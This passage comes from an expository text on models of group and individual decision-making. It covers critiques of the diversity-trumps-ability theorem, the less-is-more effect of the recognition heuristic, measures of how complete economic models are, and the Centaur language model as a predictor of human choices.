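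Parliaments and referendums often choose between two options, and Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold in such cases. The diversity assumption requires at least one solver who moves from the worse option to the better one. Since no solver ever moves to a worse option, she also stays at the better one if she starts there. She therefore always finds the best solution, which the difficulty assumption rules out.

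### Errors in the proof

Critics have also found mistakes in the mathematics. These are easy to repair, and repairing them does nothing for the applications.

Hong and Page took the diversity assumption to mean that somebody can always improve on a solution, but their wording only requires that somebody can move to a different one. In Thompson's counterexample, two solutions have the same value. One solver moves from the first to the second and another moves back, so somebody can always move, but nobody can get from either of them to the best solution. All the solvers together do no better than the top solver alone. The theorem is correct if no two solutions have the same value. In a reply at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, Page said that he and Hong had left this assumption out of the published sketch of their proof. He added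 that ties have zero probability when values are random.

Romaniega found another error. Hong and Page wrote that there is always a single best solver if no two solutions have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. A counterexample has four solutions with values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver is stuck at 0.1 and at 0.4 but can go from 0.5 to 1. Another can go from 0.1 or 0.4 to 0.5 but is stuck there. Both average 0.625 over the four starting points, so neither is better. Together they always find the best solution, so no random group can beat a team that includes both.

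But Hong and Page had listed uniqueness as a separate assumption, so the mistake is in a remark about the theorem, and the proof does not depend on that remark. Romaniega adds that nobody can measure real people's ability exactly, so several people may tie for first place. That is a fair objection to using the theorem to choose a team, but it does not affect the proof.

### How much a valid theorem supports

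Thompson's main objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already imply that all the solvers together always succeed and that copies of the best one sometimes fail, so the rest of the proof only requires drawing enough solvers. An easy proof isn't a fault in itself, but this one limits how much the theorem can add to a case for diverse groups. To apply the theorem, an employer needs evidence that whatever answer her team gets stuck on, at least one applicant could improve it. With that evidence, she would already know that all the applicants together would find the best answer.

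Thompson also objects to the theorem's use of copies of the same agent. An employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty people by copying them. Ten copies of a program told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would divide the walls among themselves. Romaniega likewise objects to a model in which a million Einsteins achieve no more than one Einstein.

The copies make a difference in Romaniega's small example. Suppose an employer wants two solvers and can hire each of the three only once. If she takes Solver 1 and tosses a coin to choose between the other two, who are equally good, her team scores 0.875 on average. A random pair scores 0.854. With the same solvers and the same problem, choosing the best is now slightly better. The example still shows that variety has value. Solvers 2 and 3 score 0.69 each alone but 0.81 together, more than any number of copies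 of Solver 1. (Romaniega says that no group without Solver 1 can outperform it here, which is wrong if one compares average scores.)

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He found value in her discussion of randomness. Kuehn has a point about validity, since a theorem can be obvious and assume unrealistic copies without being false. But Landemore and the universities need more than a valid theorem. Page said in defence that he and Hong wanted to find out whether a random group could ever beat a group of the best, and that a model can change how people think about ability. This defence is close to Rubinstein's view that models clarify concepts, and it does not support advice about whom to hire.

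Romaniega points out that if the assumptions hold, a large random group beats the experts and always reaches the best solution, which every member accepts. That is awkward for Landemore, because no real electorate behaves this way, so at least one of the assumptions must be false of voters. One candidate is the assumption that everyone ranks the solutions the same way, since voters often disagree about what would count as a good result.

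Hong, Page and Landemore all sent Romaniega comments on the manuscript, which he revised in January 2025. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. A defender can reply to Romaniega that diverse groups might usually win even where some assumptions are false, as they did in the ring simulation. But that reply depends on how closely the ring resembles real problems.

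### When skill carries over to new problems

Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings with teams of nine. The random team averaged 94.82 and the best team 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But Grim and colleagues deny that the best team consisted of experts. On one ring, all nine top solvers had both 4 and 12 in their lists, but on the next two rings, none of the top nine had either number. Because neighbouring points have unrelated values, the top solvers on one ring were lucky, and their methods are no more likely than any others to work on the next.

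An expert should do well on new questions of the same kind. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, give the example of wine judges at a Californian competition who unknowingly tasted the same wine several times. Their scores for it typically varied by about four points on a twenty-point scale, which casts doubt on their expertise even if some happened to pick a good wine. Holman and colleagues also observe that a ring of random values represents a problem that none of the solvers understands.

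Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring to model problems that people partly understand. They gave random values only to some points and joined these points with straight slopes. They call the average distance between these points the smoothing factor. Skill now carried over from one ring to another. At a smoothing factor of 6, for example, nearly all the top solvers had 1 and 12 in their lists. The 1 let them climb a slope step by step, and the 12 let them jump across a valley.

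Random teams scored higher up to a smoothing factor of about 4, and teams of the best solvers scored higher beyond it. Their advantage was small. At a factor of 6, the best solvers averaged 0.760 and the random team averaged 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random teams regained their advantage when the solvers had more methods. At a smoothing factor of 8, teams of the best solvers won when the longest step was 12, but random teams won when it was 24. As a rough rule, random teams did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. Random selection also worked better for larger teams, while choosing the best solvers worked better for smaller ones. Holman and colleagues found that changing how members deliberate can also restore the random team's advantage.

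This robustness analysis shows that neither diverse groups nor high-ability groups always win, even in this simple family of models. The margins are also narrow, about two points out of 100 on the random ring and less than half a point at a smoothing factor of 6. Even a small loss of value from misunderstandings in a mixed team could reverse the ranking.

Thompson suspected that the random teams won because they were random, as randomness often improves computer algorithms. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But that measure compares two lists place by place, so it counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. The ten lists 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 4, and so on, wrapping around to 10, 1, 2, are as diverse as possible by this measure. When steps can be as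 long as 20, these lists use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while ten random lists use about 16 on average.

Grim and colleagues found that teams chosen to use as many different step lengths as possible beat random ones. Daniel Singer's 2019 paper *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the same conclusion. Thompson's own data fit this explanation. In the run she prints, the ten best solvers use ten different step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers use 19. Choosing at random is therefore just an easy way to get variety, and an employer who knows how her applicants work can do better by choosing people whose methods complement one another than by choosing at random.

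A model can also let high ability and diversity go together. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz say the Hong–Page model's main deficiency is that its high-ability teams are practically clones. Their own model has twenty possible skills, and a problem is harder if fewer of them can solve it. For example, one pair of people might have two skills each, with none in common, and succeed with each skill half the time. Another pair might share the same two skills and succeed with each 70% of the time. If only one of the twenty skills can solve the problem, and nobody knows in advance which, the varied pair has a 10% chance and the abler pair 9.1%. If any skill can solve it, the varied pair has a 94% chance and the abler pair 99%. Geller and Misiurewicz say they do not know whether real situations fit their model.

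### Refuting a rule and recommending a policy

In *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, Mayo-Wilson argues that Hong and Page showed it is not a conceptual truth that the best team always consists of the best individuals. Many people infer this rule from cases like relay races, where a coach should pick the fastest runners. Because the rule is supposed to hold in every possible case, a single model in which it fails is enough to refute it, however odd the model is, and Hong and Page do not have to show that their model fits any real team. Mayo-Wilson also gives a more familiar example, conjecturing that in 2003 a random team of professional basketball players would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, then the best player in the league, because somebody on the random team would have passed and defended.

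Somebody who recommends a policy based on a theorem has to show that the theorem applies. Mayo-Wilson imagines that you are choosing explorers for the American West in the eighteenth century. Your modellers tell you to take varied specialists if the country is rugged and the best mapmakers if it is not. They add that the advice may change if some people explore in ways the modellers haven't thought of. You don't know how many ways of exploring there are, or how rugged the country is, since that is part of what you are sending people to find out.

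Scientists often have a partial answer to the first difficulty. Medical researchers know from experience that a drug's effect usually rises with the dose in an S-shaped curve, and they can test that assumption as results come in. The second difficulty seems harder to Mayo-Wilson. Hong and Page drew their solvers from every possible list of steps. People who went to the same schools and trained for the same profession probably use only a few possible methods, so a random selection of them may bring little variety.

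It is also unclear whether smoothness and the range of methods are the features that matter most. In these models, adding a member can never make a team worse, but in reality it can. Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to a commuter working out how fast to walk from the bus stop when she could save 25 minutes by taking the train.

Karge's voting model is closer to what a policy-maker could use, because it shows how much diversity is worth as much as a given gain in competence. Voters choose independently except that each sometimes copies an opinion leader, and a group is more diverse if its members copy less. Suppose voters are on average 40 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one, and copy the leader 10% of the time. If the leader always backs wrong options, cutting the copying from 10% to 3.6% raises the guaranteed minimum chance of a correct result as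 much as raising the voters' advantage from 40 points to 50. A researcher could try to estimate these quantities for a real committee, but would still have to check that its members influence one another in this simple way.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether and when it does. The employer with 1,000 applicants can still learn from them that a total score doesn't show which questions each applicant got wrong. If two of the top scorers missed the same questions, the second may add less to the team than a lower scorer who got those questions right. The employer can check which questions each applicant missed before deciding whom to hire.

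## Can knowing less lead to better choices?

Extra information usually improves a choice, as when an employer checks which questions each applicant missed. But in 2002 the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer proved in *Models of Ecological Rationality* that, under certain conditions, someone who has heard of only some of the options will choose more accurately than someone who has heard of them all. They called this a less-is-more effect.

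The idea began with a failed experiment. In *The recognition heuristic*, Goldstein (2011) recalls that a colleague, Ulrich Hoffrage, needed an easy and a hard set of questions for German students. He chose the populations of German cities for the easy set and American cities for the hard one. The students did slightly better on the American cities, and for days nobody in the group could explain why.

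Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and all of the Germans did. Their explanation was that not having heard of a city is a clue to its size, so someone who recognises only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger. They call this rule the recognition heuristic. About half of the Germans could use it because they had never heard of San Antonio, but the Americans knew both cities and could not.

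The rule works for cities because newspapers write more about large ones. Across 83 German cities, population correlated 0.70 with mentions in the *Chicago Tribune*, and mentions correlated 0.79 with the number of Chicago residents who had heard of the city. The rule works less well where fame depends on something other than size. Among residents of Berlin, recognition picked out the larger of two Indian cities 95% of the time but the larger of two seas only 64% of the time.

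### Three sisters and a hundred cities

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. Each question names two cities at random and asks which is larger. Let *N* be the number of cities and *n* the number that a sister recognises. Her accuracy is *a* when she recognises one city of the pair and chooses it, and *b* when she recognises both and has to rely on whatever else she knows. When she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. Weighting each accuracy by the number of pairs of that kind gives her expected score:

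*f*(*n*) = [2*n*(*N* − *n*)*a* + (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)*b*] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6 for all three sisters. The youngest has never heard of any German city, the middle sister has heard of 50, and the eldest has heard of all 100.

| | Youngest | Middle | Eldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with neither city recognised | 4,950 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Pairs with one recognised | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
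| Pairs with both recognised | 0 | 1,225 | 4,950 |
| Expected score | 50% | 67.6% | 60% |

The middle sister wins because only she can use the recognition heuristic. Recognising 60 items would give the best score, 68.1%.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer proved that partial ignorance beats full recognition whenever *a* exceeds *b* and both stay fixed as *n* changes. They did this by locating the peak of the curve, but one can also see it by comparing the scores for recognising 99 cities and all 100. A girl who recognises 99 cities scores 60.4%. When she learns the hundredth name, she can no longer use recognition on the 99 questions that include it, so her accuracy on them falls from 80% to 60%. If nothing else changes, her total score falls to 60%.

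But she may well gain knowledge too, and if she gains enough to raise *b* from 0.6 to 0.605, her score rises instead. The eldest sister has been studying hard for her school-leaving exams, so she has probably learned more than names. If *b* is 0.7 for her and 0.6 for anyone who recognises fewer cities, she scores 70% and beats them all. The middle sister's lead was 7.6 points, and the model left out a difference worth 10 points to the eldest, so *m* + *d* is below zero. The ranking therefore reverses, even though *a* is still greater than *b* for both sisters.

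The effect disappears here because *b* rises as people recognise more cities. If *b* were high but the same for everyone, say 0.7, the effect would remain, and people who recognised 75 cities would score best, at 72.6%. If *b* rose steadily from 0.6 at 50 cities to 0.7 at 100, nobody would outscore a person who recognised all 100 by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

The eldest sister also has a remedy that the formula leaves out, which is to keep a list of the cities she recognised before she began studying. If those were the same 50 cities that her sister recognises, she can still choose the listed city whenever a question pairs it with an unlisted one, and be right on 80% of those questions. She would then score 70.1% overall, even with *b* at 0.6. The list would help her in the same way that moving a key from one pocket to the other would help the absent-minded driver. Learning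 the new names hurts her only if she forgets which ones used to be unfamiliar.

### The original experiments

Goldstein and Gigerenzer first tested whether people use the rule. They gave 22 students at the University of Chicago every possible pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities. When a student recognised only one city in a pair, she chose it 90% of the time on average.

Another 21 students had a reason not to choose the city they recognised. They learned that German cities with a football team in the top league are larger than those without one in 78% of pairs, and that four well-known cities have no team. They then judged which was larger, one of these four or a city they had never heard of, which might have a team. They still chose the city they recognised in 273 of 296 cases.

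Two further experiments looked for the less-is-more effect itself. In one, 52 Chicago students answered 100 questions about the 22 largest American cities and 100 about the 22 largest German ones. They got 71.1% right for their own country and 71.4% for Germany, where they recognised only about half of the cities. The difference is too small to show a less-is-more effect, though the closeness of the scores is surprising. A student who knew only the five largest American cities in order, and guessed the rest, would have scored 71%. But the German questions may have been easier. Smithson (2010) objects in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic* that one cannot sensibly compare scores on two different sets of cities.

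The other experiment used one set of cities throughout. Sixteen residents of Munich judged pairs of American cities in four weekly sessions, during which unfamiliar names gradually became familiar. On 100 questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. This is better evidence, but it covers a special case. Each of those questions paired a city the participant had recognised at the start with one they had not, and new familiarity could lower accuracy the most on such pairs. The experiment also taught people only the names of cities, so *b* had little chance to rise. Outside a laboratory, people who hear of a city usually learn something about it too.

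According to a correction notice, the studies in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's article overlap with ones they had published earlier, so the earlier publications are not separate evidence.

### Do *a* and *b* stay fixed?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer acknowledged in the original article that both values usually vary as one person learns more names. To test whether this mattered, they had a computer program learn the names of 83 German cities in order of fame, beginning with Munich and Berlin, and tested it on every pair after each new name. Its accuracy rose and then fell. They repeated the test with a program that also learned facts about each city, such as whether it had a football team in the top league. With two facts per city, the program did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised 23. Even with nine facts, a slight effect remained.

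The simulation shows that the effect can occur without fixed values. But the program always learned the same few kinds of fact, however many cities it recognized. People who have heard of more cities may also know more about each one, or know facts that are more useful.

Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, looked for this in ten data sets from real people, on subjects from the size of Swiss cities to the success of football teams. On average *a* was greater than *b* in all ten, but accuracy showed signs of falling at high levels of recognition in only some of them. In nine of the ten, people who recognised more things also tended to have a higher *b*, though the correlations were mostly modest, between 0.06 and 0.38. The link between *a* and *n* was positive in some data sets and negative in others.

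Pachur then simulated people who varied in these ways. The simulations confirmed that *a* > *b* no longer guarantees the effect once the values can vary, and that changes in *b* matter much more than changes in *a*. When Pachur used the correlations from the ten data sets, the predicted effect shrank for every data set, by 4% to 92%.

The largest reduction was for a study by Snook and Cullen, who asked people which of two ice hockey players had scored more career points. With fixed values, the formula predicted that someone who recognised fewer players would beat someone who recognised more in 2.4% of comparisons. With the observed correlations, it predicted 0.2%. Yet Snook and Cullen's analysis had suggested that accuracy fell among those who recognised the most players. A correlation describes only a straight-line trend, so it can miss some of the change in *a* and *b*.

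Smithson shows that comparing *a* with *b* at a single value of *n* can mislead in both directions. Ten cities form 45 pairs. In one of Smithson's examples, a person who recognises six of the cities gets 17 of 24 pairs right by recognition, 14 of 15 by knowledge and an expected 3 of the remaining 6 by guessing, for a total of 34. If she recognised all ten, she would get only 30. She does better with six even though *a* is 0.71 and *b* is 0.93, because her knowledge is a good guide to those six cities but a poor guide to the rest. In another example, she gets 28 pairs right with six cities and 35 with all ten, although *a* is 0.67 and *b* is 0.6, which a careless reader of the theorem would take to mean that she does better with six. The outcome depends on which cities a person learns first, and that can't be worked out from *a* and *b* at a single value of *n*.

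The most direct test came later, when Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, had 225 students at the University of California, Irvine, judge pairs of German, American, Italian and British cities and mark the names they recognised. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose that city about ten times as often as the other, and those choices were right 74% of the time. When they recognised both, they were right 64% of the time. If these two accuracy rates stayed the same however many cities a person recognised, the formula would predict a score of 67% for someone who recognised 70 out of 100 cities, three points more than for someone who recognised them all.

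Lee found no such peak. Accuracy rose slightly with the number of cities recognised, and the data favoured a steady rise over a rise and fall by at least 15 to 1. This was because *a* was about 0.9 or higher for students who recognised very few cities or nearly all of them, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for those in the middle. Students who recognised few cities knew the biggest ones, and those who recognised nearly all missed only some of the smallest, but those in between recognised a more haphazard selection. Recognition was therefore least accurate for the people who could use it most often. If *a* and *b* are both 0.65 for someone who recognises 50 out of 100 cities, she scores 61%, while someone who recognises all 100 with the same *b* scores 65%.

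In Lee's data *b* was roughly constant, although a gradual rise was also possible, but in nearly all of Pachur's data sets it tended to rise with *n*. Pachur offered this rise as one explanation of why the effect may be rare. Most of Lee's students who recognised nearly every city were judging American cities, so Lee's evidence about high recognition comes mainly from one country. All these researchers had to rely on people's reports of which names they had heard before. If some reports are wrong, the measured values of *a* and *b* can change with *n* even when the true ones do not. None of this justifies assuming that *a* and *b* are fixed, but it leaves some doubt about how, and how much, they change.

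### How often less is more

The effect appears in some studies but not in all. Pachur describes one in which people picked the wealthiest person from a set of Britons, and did better when they did not recognise everybody in the set. In another, however, people forecast the matches of the 2004 European football championship, and those who had heard of all or nearly all of the teams did best. The effect can also be too small to distinguish from chance without many participants. With *a* fixed at 0.8 and *b* at 0.7, the largest possible advantage is 2.6 points.

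Even when researchers find a less-is-more effect, it may not come from the recognition heuristic. *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic* (Beaman, Smith and colleagues, 2010) describes someone who knows only whether each city she recognises is in the larger or the smaller half. Say she recognises the 25 largest and the 50 smallest of 100 cities (perhaps she follows golf, and many famous courses are near small towns). She chooses a city that she knows is in the larger half and rejects one that she knows is in the smaller half. If both are in the same half, or she recognises neither, she guesses. She scores about 82%. When she learns that the remaining 25 cities are also in the larger half, she can no longer tell them from the 25 largest, and her score falls to 75%. She never treated recognition itself as a clue, so a fall in accuracy as people learn more does not prove that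 they were using the heuristic.

Goldstein responds to the mixed results by arguing that nobody should expect a rule to work everywhere, and that it is more useful to ask in which environments it succeeds or fails. Similarly, a strategy in game theory is rational only for games with certain features. On this view, the theorem gives the conditions under which to expect a less-is-more effect but doesn't imply anything about how common they are, so a study that finds no effect where *b* rises with *n* does not contradict it.

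This reply is fair and consistent with what Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote in 2002. It also limits what striking examples can show. In 2009 the BBC asked radio listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, and 82% in London correctly said Detroit, compared with 65% in New York. But Goldstein insists that a fair test needs a representative sample of pairs, and this was only one pair. Many of the Chicago students thought Bonn was Germany's largest city, when it was the 23rd largest. A quiz comparing Bonn with Essen, a much larger city that gets little newspaper coverage, would have made recognition look useless.

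The reply does not help somebody who cites the theorem as a reason to stay ignorant. A student who recognises half the cities on a test needs to know how accurate she would be after studying the rest. Recognition's high accuracy in Lee's data shows that the rule is useful when she has nothing better, but it does not show that she would do worse if she knew more.

She can at least find out, because Goldstein and Gigerenzer named the doubtful assumption and defined *a* and *b* so that anyone with a list of cities and some volunteers can measure them. By their formula, if she is in the middle sister's position, studying will improve her score once it raises *b* by more than 7.6 points. She does not have to settle whether Pachur or Lee is right about which value usually changes, since only the effect on her score matters. But a researcher could measure *a* and *b* perfectly and still not notice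 that the student might keep a list of the names she knew before she began studying.

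## Can a missing feature be detected before anyone names it?

Pachur and Lee suspected that *a* and *b* vary, looked for the variation, and found it. Researchers can sometimes learn that a model has missed something before they have any idea what it is, by comparing the model's errors with those of the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. If the best prediction is much better, a critic has evidence that the model lacks a pattern in the data, even if she cannot name it.

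### How much of the pattern a model captures

Suppose a shop sends out four kinds of letter in equal numbers, offering a discount, free delivery, both or neither. In the manager's model, each offer raises the chance of a purchase by 50 percentage points. She tests the model in two towns.

| Letter | Model's prediction | Buyers in town 1 | Buyers in town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither offer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
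| Free delivery only | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Discount only | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Both offers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

She scores each prediction by the squared gap between the predicted probability and what the customer did (1 for buying, 0 for not buying). Her model's average error is 0.125 in both towns. In town 1, nobody could do better from the letters alone, because a customer who gets one offer is as likely to buy as not. In town 2, someone who looked up how customers had responded to each kind of letter would have an average error of 0.045.

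The example is adapted from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, who define a model's completeness as

(*E*<sub>naive</sub> − *E*<sub>model</sub>) / (*E*<sub>naive</sub> − *E*<sub>best</sub>),

where *E*<sub>naive</sub> is the error of a crude baseline and *E*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest error that any rule using the same information could achieve. If the baseline is to predict 50% for everyone, its error is 0.25. The manager's model is then 100% complete in town 1 and 61% complete in town 2 (0.125 divided by 0.205).

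Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts for each situation whatever people typically did in that situation before. They test the table on data they did not use to build it. Because the table contains no theory, it can show that a model omits something but cannot explain the omission. It also needs many observations of every situation. When there are too few, researchers can use a machine-learning algorithm instead, but its predictions may be worse than the best possible ones, which would make the model look more complete than it is.

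They applied the measure to three kinds of experiment. In the first, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount they valued as much as each of 50 lotteries. The model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In the second, people played unfamiliar two-player games in which each player had three options. The model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random play, and others respond to a mixture of those two types. In the third, online workers made up 21,975 strings of eight coin tosses that were supposed to look random. The model, in which people expect streaks to reverse, predicted the last toss from the first seven.

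| Task | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games where no option is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where players could gain much more jointly than the model's players do | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games where one option is clearly best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
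| Imitating coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Hardly any of prospect theory's error is avoidable, even though the error looks large. The coin-toss model improved by only 0.0008, but that is a seventh of the possible improvement.

In the coin-toss data, a lookup table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven tosses achieves 59% of the possible improvement, about four times as much as the model. A theorist looking for what the model misses might therefore start with how people balance the totals of heads and tails.

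In several other experiments, economic models came close to the accuracy of machine learning. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists examples that include valuing three-outcome lotteries and predicting average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. She adds that the algorithms might outperform the economic models if they had more data.

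### Features nobody recorded

A model can be 100% complete and still omit something important, because completeness is measured against the best prediction possible from the recorded features. The effects of all other features count as noise. In the lottery experiment, the recorded features were the two prizes and their probabilities. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to about 55. Differences between the students therefore mattered for prediction, but the original figure of 92% did not reflect them.

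Detecting an unrecorded feature requires a separate estimate of how much of the variation is predictable. By studying twins, biologists can estimate how much of the variation in a disease is heritable without identifying any genes. The genes they have identified often account for far less, sometimes a tenth as much. This "missing heritability" prompted them to look for what they had overlooked. A psychologist could do something similar by asking people the same question twice. If each person gives the same answer both times but answers differ between people, most of the variation isn't noise, and something about the people must explain it.

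Even if a feature is recorded, its effect can't be detected in data where it never varies. Suppose an insurer has complete records of the Houston homeowner's street, including every job loss, but only from years without a flood. A lookup table built from those records could not show that floods and job losses happen together, so a model that treats them as independent would not score worse against the table for doing so. Completeness always depends on the situations in the data, as the results for the three sets of games show.

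### Models that could fit almost anything

A model may also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, test for this by inventing data. For lotteries, they generate random valuations, requiring only that each lies between the lottery's two prizes and that a lottery plainly better than another gets a higher valuation. They fit the model to each invented data set and define its restrictiveness as its average error divided by the baseline's. A model that fits all the invented data perfectly scores 0, and one that fits it no better than the baseline scores 1.

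On 25 lotteries with only gains, prospect theory was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was 0.28. It would have fitted most sensible-looking answers fairly well, so its success with the real ones is less impressive. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the lottery is worth to them, had a restrictiveness of 0.47 but was only 27% complete. It rules out more behaviour than prospect theory does, including much of what people actually do.

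The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. This version of prospect theory has three, yet its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set with six outcomes. A one-parameter model of games, in which each player responds with some error as if the opponent played at random, was 73% complete with a restrictiveness of 0.97. This is stronger evidence of a real pattern than prospect theory's 95% completeness, because the game model would have fitted most other patterns poorly.

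A flexible model can also hide an omission. Suppose free delivery failed in town 2 because the local courier is slow. If the manager gives each kind of letter its own number, her model will fit town 2 perfectly, and she will have no reason to ask about the courier. She will discover the omission when she uses the same numbers in a town with a good courier.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that economists rarely leave a theory's parameters entirely open. Anyone who knows the literature on prospect theory, for example, expects its parameters to fall within a certain range. Einsiedler therefore took the parameters from published estimates instead of fitting them to the lottery data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, expected utility theory kept 85% of its own, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. With these parameters,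 prospect theory also ruled out about as much behaviour as disappointment aversion did. Much of the flexibility in prospect theory's formula therefore disappears when people use the theory as the literature does.

### Settings the model has not seen

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied how well a model trained in one setting predicts in another. They collected lottery valuations from 44 groups of people and compared prospect theory and expected utility theory with two "black boxes", flexible algorithms whose predictions are hard to interpret. When they trained and tested every method on the same group, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees.

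They then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted directly to the new group. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

The random forest seems to have failed mainly because the new lotteries were unlike those it had trained on, not because it had learned the quirks of one group of people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had valued the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. So when an algorithm beats a theory, the theory has probably missed something about situations like those in the data, but the algorithm may be a worse guide than the theory in other situations.

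One remedy is to cover many more situations. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had people choose between two gambles in almost 10,000 different problems. They then trained neural networks on the choices under different assumptions. One network could learn any curve for the value of money but had to combine outcomes as expected utility theory does. Another could also learn any distortion of probabilities. A third could value each gamble in any way, as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble on offer. A network without that restriction predicted the choices best.

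This procedure shows roughly where the omission lies. The network improved when it could evaluate both gambles together, so theories that value each one separately must be leaving something out. Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model that switches between two value curves and two probability curves depending on the problem. It predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network.

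Part of what the networks learned may have come from the way the data were collected. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that when one gamble was plainly better than the other, Peterson's online participants were closer to choosing at random than participants in a laboratory study. A network trained on the laboratory data, with random error added to its choices, predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. An adviser who wants to know how people value gambles should not treat a participant's inattention as a missing part of the theory.

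### Ten million choices

In *Centaur* (2024; revised version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues extended this approach from gambles to much of experimental psychology. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, on written records of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

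Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find an omission. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated an explanation of their choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the rule with one that weighs both considerations, and the new rule predicted choices about as well as Centaur. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find the choices to examine, but they had to work out for themselves what those choices had in common.

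Critics have mostly attacked a larger claim. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that Binz and colleagues toned this down for publication. He argues that Centaur leads instead to a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating a match in behaviour as a sign that the model and the human mind work alike. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven.

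Bowers's result is a particular problem for using Centaur to study bounded agents, because Centaur lacks one of the best-known human bounds. It matters less for using Centaur as a detector. To reveal that a rule about product ratings is incomplete, Centaur only has to predict those choices better than the rule does, by whatever means. But the memory test also suggests that good predictions in 160 experiments do not guarantee good ones in the next, so researchers should check Centaur's accuracy on each new task before attributing the difference to a flaw in the theory.

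### Behaviour as the best use of limited resources

Centaur learns what people do without any account of why. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, instead derive behaviour from the best use of limited mental resources. A modeller first describes the problem the mind has to solve. She then specifies which procedures the mind could use and how much time or effort each takes, and works out which one best balances accuracy against time and effort. Next she compares that procedure's predictions with what people do. If they differ, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and repeats the analysis.

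One of the best-known applications is to anchoring. People estimating a number often start from one that comes to mind, the anchor, and adjust it, but usually not far enough. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues modelled this as a series of small adjustments, each of which takes time.

In a simplified version, a woman's anchor is 32 units away from the answer she would reach with unlimited time. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap and costs her 6 points, and she loses a point for every unit by which she finally misses. After *k* adjustments her total loss is

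32/2<sup>*k*</sup> + 6*k*.

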